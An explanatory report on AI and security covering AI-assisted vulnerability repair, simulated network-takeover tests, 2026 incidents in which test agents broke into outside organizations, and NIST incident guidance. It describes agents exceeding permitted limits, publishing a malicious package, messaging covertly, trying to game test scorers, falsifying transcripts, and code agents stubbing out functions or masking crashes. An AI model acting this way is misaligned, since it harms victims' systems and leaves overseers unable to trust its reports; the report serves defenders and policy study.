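Nielsen raises the more extreme possibility of "recipes for ruin", technologies that could wreck civilization and would be trivial to make if we knew how. An example would be a way to make a city-destroying bomb from ordinary kitchen supplies. Hardening could not plausibly protect every city from such a bomb, and police could not watch every kitchen. Nielsen thinks the only sensible way to govern such a recipe is never to discover it. Bostrom calls a world that contains such dangers a vulnerable world. Nielsen thinks that if ours is one, d/acc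 is a good start but does not address the main long-run problem. It could even make the problem worse, because defensive research can uncover a recipe by accident. Nobody knows whether such recipes exist, and a society that avoided all research that might lead to one would give up a great deal of medicine.

### Armor the sheep, or hunt the wolves?

Buterin takes his preference for reducing vulnerability furthest in his 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AI ends up killing most or all of humanity. He writes that defenses should mostly "armor the sheep" and do less to "hunt down all the wolves". Finding every attacker in advance would require universal surveillance by one dominant power. Rival countries would not accept that, and a powerful AI could take over the surveillance system and use it to attack.

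Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, agreed in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that armoring the sheep is better where there is a choice, but argued that often there isn't one. Societies limit murder by catching murderers, he wrote, because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. He wants to decide case by case. Buterin had conceded part of this in 2023, when he wrote that nobody wants a world where everyone has to wear body armor.

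The murder example is a good one, but it doesn't support everything that "hunting wolves" might include. Detectives usually start work after a killing, with a body and some suspects, and don't need to watch the whole population. Starting that late is tolerable because most murderers kill few people and the threat of prison deters some would-be killers. An engineered virus, however, might kill millions before anyone knew that an attack had happened, and Buterin notes that nobody may be able to tell who released it. The case for armor is therefore strongest where a single attack could be enormous, and the case for hunting where attacks are small, frequent and traceable.

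Cost and convenience matter too. Body armor for eight billion people would be expensive and unpleasant to wear, and would still leave their heads exposed. A software company can protect a billion phones with one update. Kokotajlo's objection largely doesn't apply to defenses that protect many people at once and require little effort from them, such as filtered air or a secure operating system.

His objection is stronger when the AI systems are more capable than anyone defending against them. Kokotajlo thinks the world might cope with some misaligned AIs as long as the most powerful ones were trustworthy. If the most powerful ones were misaligned, defenders might have to rely on those same AIs to design their defenses.

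## Can AI-assisted repair make software harder to attack?

AI has made it much quicker to find software flaws and write fixes for them, but it has done less to speed up checking the fixes and getting people to install them. Attackers can use the same tools to find flaws, so the benefit to defenders depends on how fast they can complete all of these steps.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

Suppose a program that displays photos sets aside 1,000 bytes of memory for each caption and copies in the file's caption, whatever its length. A 5,000-byte caption would overwrite neighboring memory. An attacker who chose the extra bytes carefully might make the computer run their own instructions and so take control of it when someone opens the photo. Programmers call this flaw a buffer overflow.

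Someone first has to find the flaw. People can read the code, or they can use fuzzing, in which a program feeds in huge numbers of malformed files and watches for crashes. Fuzzing works well on a flaw like this one but badly when a file must follow a strict format to reach the flaw, because random changes to a spreadsheet almost never produce another valid spreadsheet. A language model can read the code, work out what format it requires and write a suitable file.

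The finder then shows that the flaw is real by producing a file that triggers it. A programmer writes a patch, in this case a check on the caption's length, and tests that the file no longer crashes the program and that ordinary photos still open. An outsider who finds the flaw usually reports it privately to the program's maintainers, who have to confirm it, fix it and release a new version.

People then have to install the patch, and until they do, its release can help attackers. An attacker can compare the old version with the new one to find the flaw, then use it against any computer that hasn't been updated.

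### How well can AI find and patch flaws by itself?

The largest competition in automated repair so far was the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Each finalist built a system that had to run for about 143 hours without human help, on a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language model credits. The organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, including the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark. Most were new flaws modeled on old ones, so that a language model could not simply remember the answer. A patch earned up to six points, and an input that triggered a flaw earned up to two. Late submissions earned less, and wrong ones were penalized.

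DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the competing systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. The teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average.

DARPA also put the cost at about $152 per task, but that is not the cost per repaired flaw. In the slides for DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task meant any successful submission, and some of those were only verdicts on whether a bug report was valid. The same slides put total spending at $359,000. The teams patched 54 flaws, 43 planted and 11 real, so the cost per patched flaw was about $6,600. One good system working alone might cost less per patch, since this figure includes seven systems searching the same code. Even $6,600 would be cheap for fixing a flaw that could shut down a hospital.

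The real flaws are better evidence than the planted ones because nobody put them there to be found. The systems discovered 18, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. CyberScoop reported that they patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. This gap is serious because much operating-system and industrial software is written in C. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches, which still leaves about half unrepaired.

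They also tested how much of this success depended on AI. An ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws in the same programs, 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit language models for most of that gain. For 15 of those 22 flaws, though, the task pointed the system to a recent code change, which narrowed the search.

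The AI agents' patches were less reliable than their automatic test results suggested. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI coding agents an input that triggered each of 63 flaws and asked them to fix the flaws. Claude Code's patches passed every automatic test for 53 flaws, but human reviewers judged 20 of those patches wrong. The other agent's patches passed for 57 flaws, and reviewers rejected 26 of them. Some of the rejected patches hid the crash without fixing its cause, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of turns. One stopped an image library from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colors at their edges. The language models cost about $340 for the whole experiment, and checking their work took two person-weeks.

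The finalists' accuracy ranged from 23% to 100%. The team that reached 100% submitted only patches that had passed strict checks, including a few minutes of fuzzing after each repair. Reliability mattered at least as much as clever methods. The systems that came second and third stopped working partway through the final, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard techniques would have finished in the top three if it had kept running.

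### Thousands of flaws and few patches

DARPA then paid the finalists to work on real software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux.

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic began a much larger effort called Project Glasswing. It gave about 50 organizations a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could search their own software for flaws before attackers had anything similar. It extended access to about 150 more in June. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It added that progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch the flaws that AI finds.

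Anthropic also used the model to search open-source projects, and the figures from that search show where a backlog forms. The figures all come from Anthropic, as reported by Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, by the Cloud Security Alliance, and in Build Fast with AI's blog post *Project Glasswing* (2026).

| What had happened by May 22, 2026 | Number of flaws |
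|---|---|
| The model flagged a possible flaw | 23,019 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 1,752, of which 90.6% were real |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 1,596, across 281 projects |
| Maintainers had confirmed a patch | 97 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 6% of the flaws reported to them. The project was less than two months old and some reports were probably only days old, so the share has probably risen since. But 281 projects had made 97 patches in total, while Mozilla, which has paid security staff, reportedly fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, and a volunteer who receives 50 accurate reports from a model in a week has months of work to do.

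Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, is more suspicious. He welcomes the discoveries but finds it strange that almost none of the flaws have patches, and he objects that Anthropic has not released the details that would let outsiders check its claims. He also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Epoch AI reports a similar objection from skeptics, who point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that GPT-5.5's release caused no catastrophe. If several models are about equally good, both defenders and attackers have more tools to choose from.

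Installing patches takes even longer. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, a report on the challenge's final, an official at the US health research agency ARPA-H said that health care organizations take 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. A hospital that took that long would still be exposed for more than a year, even if a model wrote the patch in 45 minutes instead of a month. The delay may be justified, because someone has to check that the update won't disrupt a ward and find a time to take the machine out of use. These delays become more dangerous as more attackers gain access to capable models.

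AI could help here by testing whether a patch works on an organization's own equipment, a skill that entrants in the DARPA contest had to develop. Few operators of critical infrastructure have accepted this help. Theori, which came third, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some organizations thought their own security staff were enough, and others wanted the help but could not get permission. Trail of Bits, which came second, has had more success working with the US health department on medical devices.

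### Rewriting code in a safer language

Patching removes flaws one at a time, but switching to another programming language can remove a whole class of them. In C, the programmer decides when memory can be reused. If one part of a program frees some memory and another part keeps using it, an attacker may be able to put their own data there. Memory-safe languages prevent such mistakes. Rust does so mostly by refusing to compile code that might use freed memory, and by stopping the program if it tries to write past the end of a block of memory.

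The obstacle has been that rewriting a large program by hand can take years. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a rewrite that took 11 days. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, and its core was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, had grown tired of repeatedly fixing the same kinds of memory errors.

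Sumner began by spending three hours with Claude, Anthropic's model, writing a guide to translating Zig into Rust. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude translated all 1,448. One copy wrote each piece, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another made corrections. The first attempt to compile the result produced about 16,000 errors, which the copies fixed. They then repaired the program until it passed all of Bun's existing tests, which made more than a million checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version unchanged.

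The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or 31 cents per line. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. At the same price per line, translating Wireshark's 4.9 million lines of C would cost about $1.5 million, although a larger program with weaker tests could easily cost more.

Sumner still watched the output for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when something went wrong. At one point, copies of Claude were putting empty placeholders in place of functions that would not compile. He also checked that the tests were not being skipped.

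The rewrite introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed, and removed 128 old ones. One of the new bugs was a limit set far too low, which exposed an old error from the Zig code that made the program try to write past the end of a list. On Mac and Linux, the Zig version had no check to stop such a write, which might have given an attacker a way in. Rust's memory safety made the new version crash instead. A crash can still take a service offline, but it doesn't give an attacker control of the machine.

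Some risk remains because about 4% of Bun's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler's usual guarantees do not fully apply. Bun also still depends on large C and C++ libraries, including its JavaScript engine. Rust's memory safety does not prevent logic errors, such as showing one customer another customer's invoices.

Sumner's account is not independent, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an unreleased Anthropic model. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, found the names of 563 Rust files inside Anthropic's coding tool, which confirms that the new version was in real use. That shows it works, but not how much harder it is to attack. Sumner reports bugs, memory use and speed, but does not count the security holes in the old and new versions. The reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code, so they may have shared its blind spots,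 leaving only the tests and Sumner's own reading to catch what they missed. A project without such thorough tests would have much less protection.

### Proving code correct and containing the damage

Tests check only some of the inputs a program might receive. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and trying them at a billion per second would take 585 years. Formal verification covers all of them with a mathematical proof. An engineer writes a specification, such as "this function never copies more than 1,000 bytes". A person or an AI then writes a proof that the code always meets it, and a small program checks every step of the proof.

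Writing such proofs has been slow work done by a few specialists. It suits AI well, because a wrong proof does no harm when the checker rejects it. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that when answers are easy to check, it makes sense to try an enormous number of times, because only one attempt has to succeed. This also applies to attackers, who can usually tell at once whether a break-in worked.

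AI can't settle what the specification should be. "Never copy more than 1,000 bytes" is easy to write down, but "only the right people can see a patient's record" is much harder, because somebody has to decide whether that includes a locum doctor on a night shift. A proof shows only that the code matches the specification, so it doesn't protect against a wrong specification or a flaw in the chip.

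Isolation limits what an attacker gains from each flaw that remains in a system. A web browser, for example, runs each website in a sandbox, a compartment with very little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker who exploits a flaw in how the browser displays a page then needs a second flaw to reach the user's files. A company can likewise keep its visitors' Wi-Fi separate from its payroll system. Unlike patching, isolation works even against flaws that nobody has found. AI can help programmers split software into compartments, but people have to decide what each compartment may reach, and they will be tempted to open gaps when the barriers slow their work.

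### Can AI take over a whole network?

Most serious attacks involve many steps beyond exploiting a flaw in one program. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to measure how far a model could get in such an attack. The full attack takes 32 steps, from first scouting the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

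Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts the following month. With so few attempts, part of that improvement could be luck. The newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder describes this simulation as an industrial control system.

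AISI says that neither simulated network had active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. It therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network, and it has begun building harder simulations that include defenders.

This matters a lot when an attack has 32 steps. Suppose a security team had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of noticing and stopping the attack at each step. The attacker would get through all 32 undetected only 19% of the time, and a success rate of 6 in 10 would fall to about 1 in 9. The tests are therefore good evidence about small companies that nobody monitors for attacks, and weaker evidence about banks. A company with every patch installed could still be easy to take over if nobody looks at its alarms.

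### Will developers or attackers search harder?

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin expects software to end up favoring defenders because developers will find the flaws before release. He says this depends on powerful bug-finding tools being openly available, since if only an attacker had one, they would find many flaws in the short term. He expects some bugs to remain, because people will keep using AI to write more software rather than to perfect unimportant software, and because they will sometimes fail to describe what they want. In his view, neither kind of bug would give an attacker control of the systems that keep people alive.

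Buterin admits that he is more optimistic than most cybersecurity experts. Part of his evidence is a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, from a survey that an AI research tool compiled. The trend assumes the best available security methods, so it is weak evidence about the software of an ordinary water company.

Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the main reason for doubt in *Tipping the Scales* (2025). He accepts that AI probably favors defenders for now, but points out that the strongest models are expensive to run and do better the longer they run. A defender has to search everything, while an attacker can spend the same sum on one promising target.

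If a thorough search of one program for vulnerabilities costs $5,000, a hospital group with 1,000 specialized programs would have to spend $5 million to search them all, while an attacker could pick one and spend $5,000. The attacker's advantage is much smaller for widely shared software. The maker of a phone operating system pays for the search once and protects every user, so even a very expensive search costs little per phone. Attackers who concentrate their spending therefore gain most against custom programs, small suppliers and neglected open-source projects.

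The number of initial flaws matters too. Suppose each search has a 50% chance of finding any given flaw, and a developer searches a program four times and patches everything found. If the program began with 20 flaws, an attacker who then searched once would have a 47% chance of finding at least one that remained. If it began with 200, the chance would be 99.8%. After three or four more rounds of searching and patching, the risk would fall to about that of the program with 20.

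These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that every search has a fresh chance of finding every flaw. In practice, rerunning the same tool tends to miss the same difficult flaws, while an attacker who pays for a much deeper search may find them. The main disagreement is over how quickly the returns to extra computing shrink. Defenders can keep up if they shrink quickly, but Withers expects complex software to keep yielding new flaws to stronger tools, at least while people build it as they do now.

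The evidence on cost is mixed. Withers notes that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold each year, though the newest models stay expensive. The DARPA finalists' tools are free to download and fairly cheap to run, but a Trail of Bits director told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 or more on searching with Claude and learn little. Withers also worries that attackers can tolerate failure better than defenders. An attacker whose program crashes can try again, but a hospital that installs a faulty patch may lose the use of its scanners. Zhang and colleagues found wrong patches, which gives that concern some support.

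His argument also leaves room for changes in how people build software, and these may be the best answer to it. A program written in Rust starts with fewer flaws, however much computing anyone buys to look for them. The Bun rewrite suggests that such changes are becoming affordable, at least for projects with good tests and a capable engineer in charge.

### What repair cannot fix

Even software with no bugs would let in someone with a stolen password, because it is designed to admit anyone who enters a valid one. Requiring a second proof of identity at login protects against this better than any patch would.

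Deceived staff are a bigger problem, and AI has made it worse. Withers reported in 2025 that experts generally saw social engineering (tricking people into giving access) as the area where the newest AI had helped attackers most. Spelling mistakes used to give many fake emails away, and language models don't make them. An accounts clerk who believes a fake message from the finance director can send the money without any software failing.

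Misconfiguration means setting up sound software in an unsafe way. A company might leave a customer database open to the whole internet because an engineer opened it to work from home one weekend and forgot to close it. AI tools can search for such mistakes, but someone has to know whether an open connection is an accident or something that a supplier depends on.

Finally, some equipment never gets patched, and much of the machinery in American infrastructure is old and poorly maintained. Models are also worse at analyzing the machine code inside such devices than the source code programmers write, so Trail of Bits had to build a new system for its work on medical devices. Even if AI finds the flaw and writes a fix, the device may have no way to install it. The owner can then replace the device or disconnect it from every network it doesn't need.

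## What did the AI break-ins of 2026 show about ordinary cyber defenses?

Before 2026, there was little direct evidence that the same defenses work against people and AI systems. Then AI agents undergoing tests at several companies exceeded their permitted limits and entered outside organizations' systems. Nobody had told them to attack those organizations, so these cases are the closest thing so far to a test of ordinary defenses against rogue AI.

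TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 unauthorized actions by agents between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The article puts the true number above 80, based on a count by its writer, an executive at the security company Mitiga. Mitiga sells protection against such incidents, so the higher figure needs some caution.

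### What the agents reached, and through which weaknesses

The largest known break-in was at Hugging Face in July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that services use to log in. The company found no tampering with its public models or published software. OpenAI's technical report adds that agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

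The agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's software that the company did not know about. Installing every available patch would therefore not have kept the agents out, but removing the exposed credentials would have taken away their starting point.

The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on July 30 required much less skill. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes them to basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. In the most serious one, the model obtained credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it took credentials from a debugging page that the company had left open to the internet.

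The model had not initially targeted the remaining victim, a security company. It had published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was the security company's malware scanner, which apparently treated packages from the registry as safe to install. The model used the scanner's credentials to get further into the company's systems.

Being small or dull may not protect an organization from AI agents. Criminals usually want something from a victim, such as money or secrets, but the agents often had no interest in the organizations they entered. In the error-page case, the model couldn't reach its assigned target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one that was poorly protected.

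The testers had misconfigured systems too. Anthropic and its testing partner both believed that the test machines had no internet access. The models read this in their instructions and so, at least at first, treated the real companies as part of the exercise. At OpenAI, many test runs shared a single credential for an internal service. In a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, agents exploited a publicly known flaw in one machine's operating system.

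Less is public about the other companies' cases. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, reports that Meta also disclosed a case in which an agent under test reached a real organization's systems. Google confirmed a breach by its Gemini model in May. OpenAI's agents breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, which delivers Australia's public health insurance. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported a fourth case from Anthropic in September.

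### What detected or stopped them

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. It used a language model to sort through its security alerts, and a pattern across several of them revealed the agents. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents were inside for about two and a half days. Most of that time fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

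Most of the other cases took far longer to come to light.

| Case | How it came to light | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious package on a public registry | The registry's security systems removed it | About 1 hour |
| Hugging Face | Its own monitoring | Agents were inside for about 2.5 days |
| False tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police | Anthropic disclosed it | 72 days |
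| Anthropic's three break-ins | Anthropic reviewed its old test records | Up to about 3 months |
| Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI notified Australia | 84 days |
| Google's May breach | Google confirmed it | About 4 months |

These figures don't all measure the same thing, since a company may know about a breach for some time before it tells the victim. But Anthropic reported that the first two organizations it reached had noticed nothing. Evidence can also be lost during a long delay. A company that deletes its access records after 60 days would have none from the day of the break-in if a warning arrived 84 days later.

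The response to the package was fast, but the model had already taken the security company's credentials. Anthropic did not learn that its model had published the package until it reviewed its records in July.

OpenAI had earlier warnings but did not act on them fully. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced it to the test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took the affected service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed the tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until an alert on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. The monitoring was better than the decisions that followed it, because the people who received the alerts did not grasp how far the agents had gone.

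Limits on access contained some of the damage. One agent took over a Hugging Face server and tried to use its credentials to read secrets stored elsewhere, but failed because the server had no permission to read them. This is least privilege, the practice of giving each person or program only the access it needs. Other agents still gained administrator-level control of a group of servers. Agents also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running without a login. Modal says that the barriers between its customers held.

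People stopped some attempts as well. AISI found that agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Cross. An open-source maintainer who received malicious code during those runs refused to accept it. Maintainers have long reviewed strangers' code before accepting it, and this works against both human and AI attackers as long as the reviewer has time to read the code.

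In October, staff at Epoch AI noticed an attack in progress. Trajectory Labs, a research company, had given AI agents an impossible task involving Epoch's mathematics test and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents then began probing Epoch's live website, as andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) recounts. Epoch set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff, and a decoy service that received 36,411 requests in three hours. When the researchers blocked direct access, agents looked for other routes. Blocks that would discourage a casual intruder may therefore only redirect an agent told to keep trying.

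### The same weaknesses serve criminals

Hugging Face's response is the best evidence that defenders can respond effectively to a break-in without knowing who the attacker is. When it disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it had already closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials, but it did not know which model was involved or who was running it. The steps would have been the same for a criminal gang. OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the source on July 21.

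The Hugging Face disclosure also describes a problem that defenders can face whether the attacker is a human or an AI. Staff wanted AI models to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The safeguards, meant to stop criminals, could not distinguish them from victims. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It now advises other organizations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

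Security specialists saw little new in the methods. "The techniques were mundane; the autonomy was not," according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, which recommends the usual remedies, including credentials that expire quickly. It was written before OpenAI's full report, and "mundane" fits Anthropic's cases better than OpenAI's, where agents found several unknown flaws and linked them together.

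In November 2026, Google reported finding a criminal whose AI system looked for software flaws by comparing programs before and after each security update, then exploited them, all without human help. According to Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google discovered the system because the attacker had left a server exposed to the internet, the same kind of mistake that let agents into several of their targets.

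Such attacks exploit unpatched flaws much faster and on a larger scale, according to enikos.gr's *Google* (2026). John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said they do not rely on groundbreaking methods. According to the same article, Google still assumes at least one human operator in its overall threat rating, so "without human help" probably describes the steps of the attack and not the decision to launch it.

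These cases suggest that exposed credentials, missing logins, unpatched software and careless configuration let in AI agents as readily as they let in criminals, so fixing them helps against both. Defenses that depend on an attacker's motives did much less. Agents attacked organizations they had no reason to single out, and there is no sign that the risk of punishment deterred them.

### Few cases, and no aim of mass harm

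Even 80 incidents would be a small and unrepresentative sample. The known cases are those that somebody detected and a company chose to disclose. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching the records of 141,006 test runs, only six of which were involved. A company that didn't search would have had nothing to report. Nobody knows how many agents tried to enter well-defended organizations and failed, so the cases can't show how often good defenses work.

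The agents also weren't trying to do much damage. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had been exchanging messages without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had been given impossible tasks and hoped to trick the scorer into passing them. Early accounts differed slightly, saying that the agents were looking for the answers. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

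Hugging Face recovered quickly partly because nobody was trying to stop it from recovering. An AI that wanted to cause mass harm might destroy backups after breaking in, or wait months before doing anything noticeable. The incident is therefore better evidence about how AI agents get in than about how much damage defenders could prevent afterwards.

METR's investigation was limited because its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A defender therefore can't rely on an agent's own record of what it did, and needs logs that the agent cannot change.

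None of the named victims runs a power grid or a water supply. The Medicare portal is an important public service, but breaking into a website is very different from controlling hospital equipment. The models also ran without some of their usual safeguards, because the tests were meant to measure their full abilities. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. Safeguards offer less protection on open-weight models, whose users can remove them.

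### Ten practices for agents that go out of bounds

On October 16, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency published guidance for such incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarizes the guidance's ten voluntary practices, which are mainly for organizations that train or test advanced agents. The agencies write "super intelligence" where most people would write "AI" because a recent executive order requires that term.

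Ordinary incident response treats a computer system as the target of an attack. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May, still listed AI as the victim or target under the working definition. The October guidance covers cases where the AI is the source. It calls these control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's rules or security measures.

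The new practices still follow a sequence similar to the one in older NIST guidance, which divided incident response into preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and a review afterwards. The additions mostly deal with the AI agent itself.

| Stage | Practices | Familiar from ordinary response | Added for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get staff and procedures ready. | Least privilege, strict lists of permitted connections, drills | Expect agents to find any gap; restrict ways to copy the model |
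| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. | Network and computer logs | Monitor the agent's reasoning; treat its output as a possible attack on the monitor |
| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyze evidence. 6. Stop the activity. | Tamper-resistant logs, revoked credentials, rebuilt machines | Keep a copy of the model; check findings with models from another family; pause similar agents |
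| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting. | Clean rebuilds, patches | Replay the incident to see if the new controls catch it; avoid training the agent to hide such behavior |
| Report | 8. Work with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Inform the public. | Notices to victims, legally required reports | Share agent transcripts with victims; report near misses |

Several practices address mistakes OpenAI made in June and July. The agencies want affected runs to shut down automatically, but OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue after the June alert. The agencies also want operators to check every control before restarting. OpenAI restarted two days after the July 5 alert without understanding how the agents had been communicating.

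The practices offer less to the organizations that agents break into. A TechRadar article points out that none of the known victims was training or testing an advanced agent when it was hit. It also criticizes the recommended monitoring for leaving out the accounts and access tokens that agents use to act on other people's systems. It calls for every agent to have its own short-lived credential and for companies to keep their own records of what each agent does.

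The definition is also hard to apply in practice. If a criminal tricks an agent into attacking someone, the agencies count the agent as instructed, so the attack is not a control incident. The victim usually can't tell whether an attack was a control incident. A hospital that finds an intruder in its network can't read the model's transcripts or shut the agent down. It has to cut off the intruder's access, replace its own credentials and rebuild its machines before it knows who or what was responsible.

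## Which disease defenses work without knowing the pathogen or the attacker?

A released virus is harder to stop than an intruder in a computer network, because it copies itself, spreads and evolves without any further action by whoever released it. Anthropic (2026) makes this point in a June policy framework and recommends defending in layers: making dangerous materials harder to get, detecting outbreaks early, and having protection ready before one starts.

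Pathogen-agnostic defenses work even when no one knows which pathogen is spreading. Air filters, for example, trap particles regardless of what they carry or who released them. A vaccine has to match the pathogen, but its protection doesn't depend on who released it. Screening of DNA orders depends on both the pathogen and the attacker, because it relies on lists of known dangers and affects only people who place orders.

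### How much AI helps an attacker now

In the largest public experiment so far, the AI models of mid-2025 gave beginners little help with laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The participants worked for eight weeks without an instructor on tasks that resemble the stages of producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

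With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the results of all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The AI group also got further on average, even though few of its members finished. The companies' safety filters were off, so they can't explain the weak result.

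AI helps beginners much more with work done entirely on a computer than with hands-on work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. AI may help less with hands-on work because that work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain only by doing it. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on tacit knowledge for security.

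A reanalysis of the trial supports their warning. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as passing a planning step that required no laboratory skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 of them had used a plan that could have worked. The other plans often failed because the models had given wrong advice. Twelve people finished the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. A new trial might well find a larger effect, but nobody can tell how large from the old transcripts.

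Scientists are a concern as well as beginners. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) says that Anthropic disclosed five worrying cases in September, and the users were scientists in all of them. enikos.gr's *New York Times*, a Greek summary of that newspaper's analysis, adds that some of the requests appeared to come from state laboratories. The same article quotes Drew Endy, a Stanford biologist who considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, but it adds that this could change as models designed for biological research improve.

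Developers have begun testing what an AI could contribute to a skilled team, or do without one, which the novice trial did not address. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked its model to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments. Sequitur Research separately measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out alone.

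### Screening DNA orders

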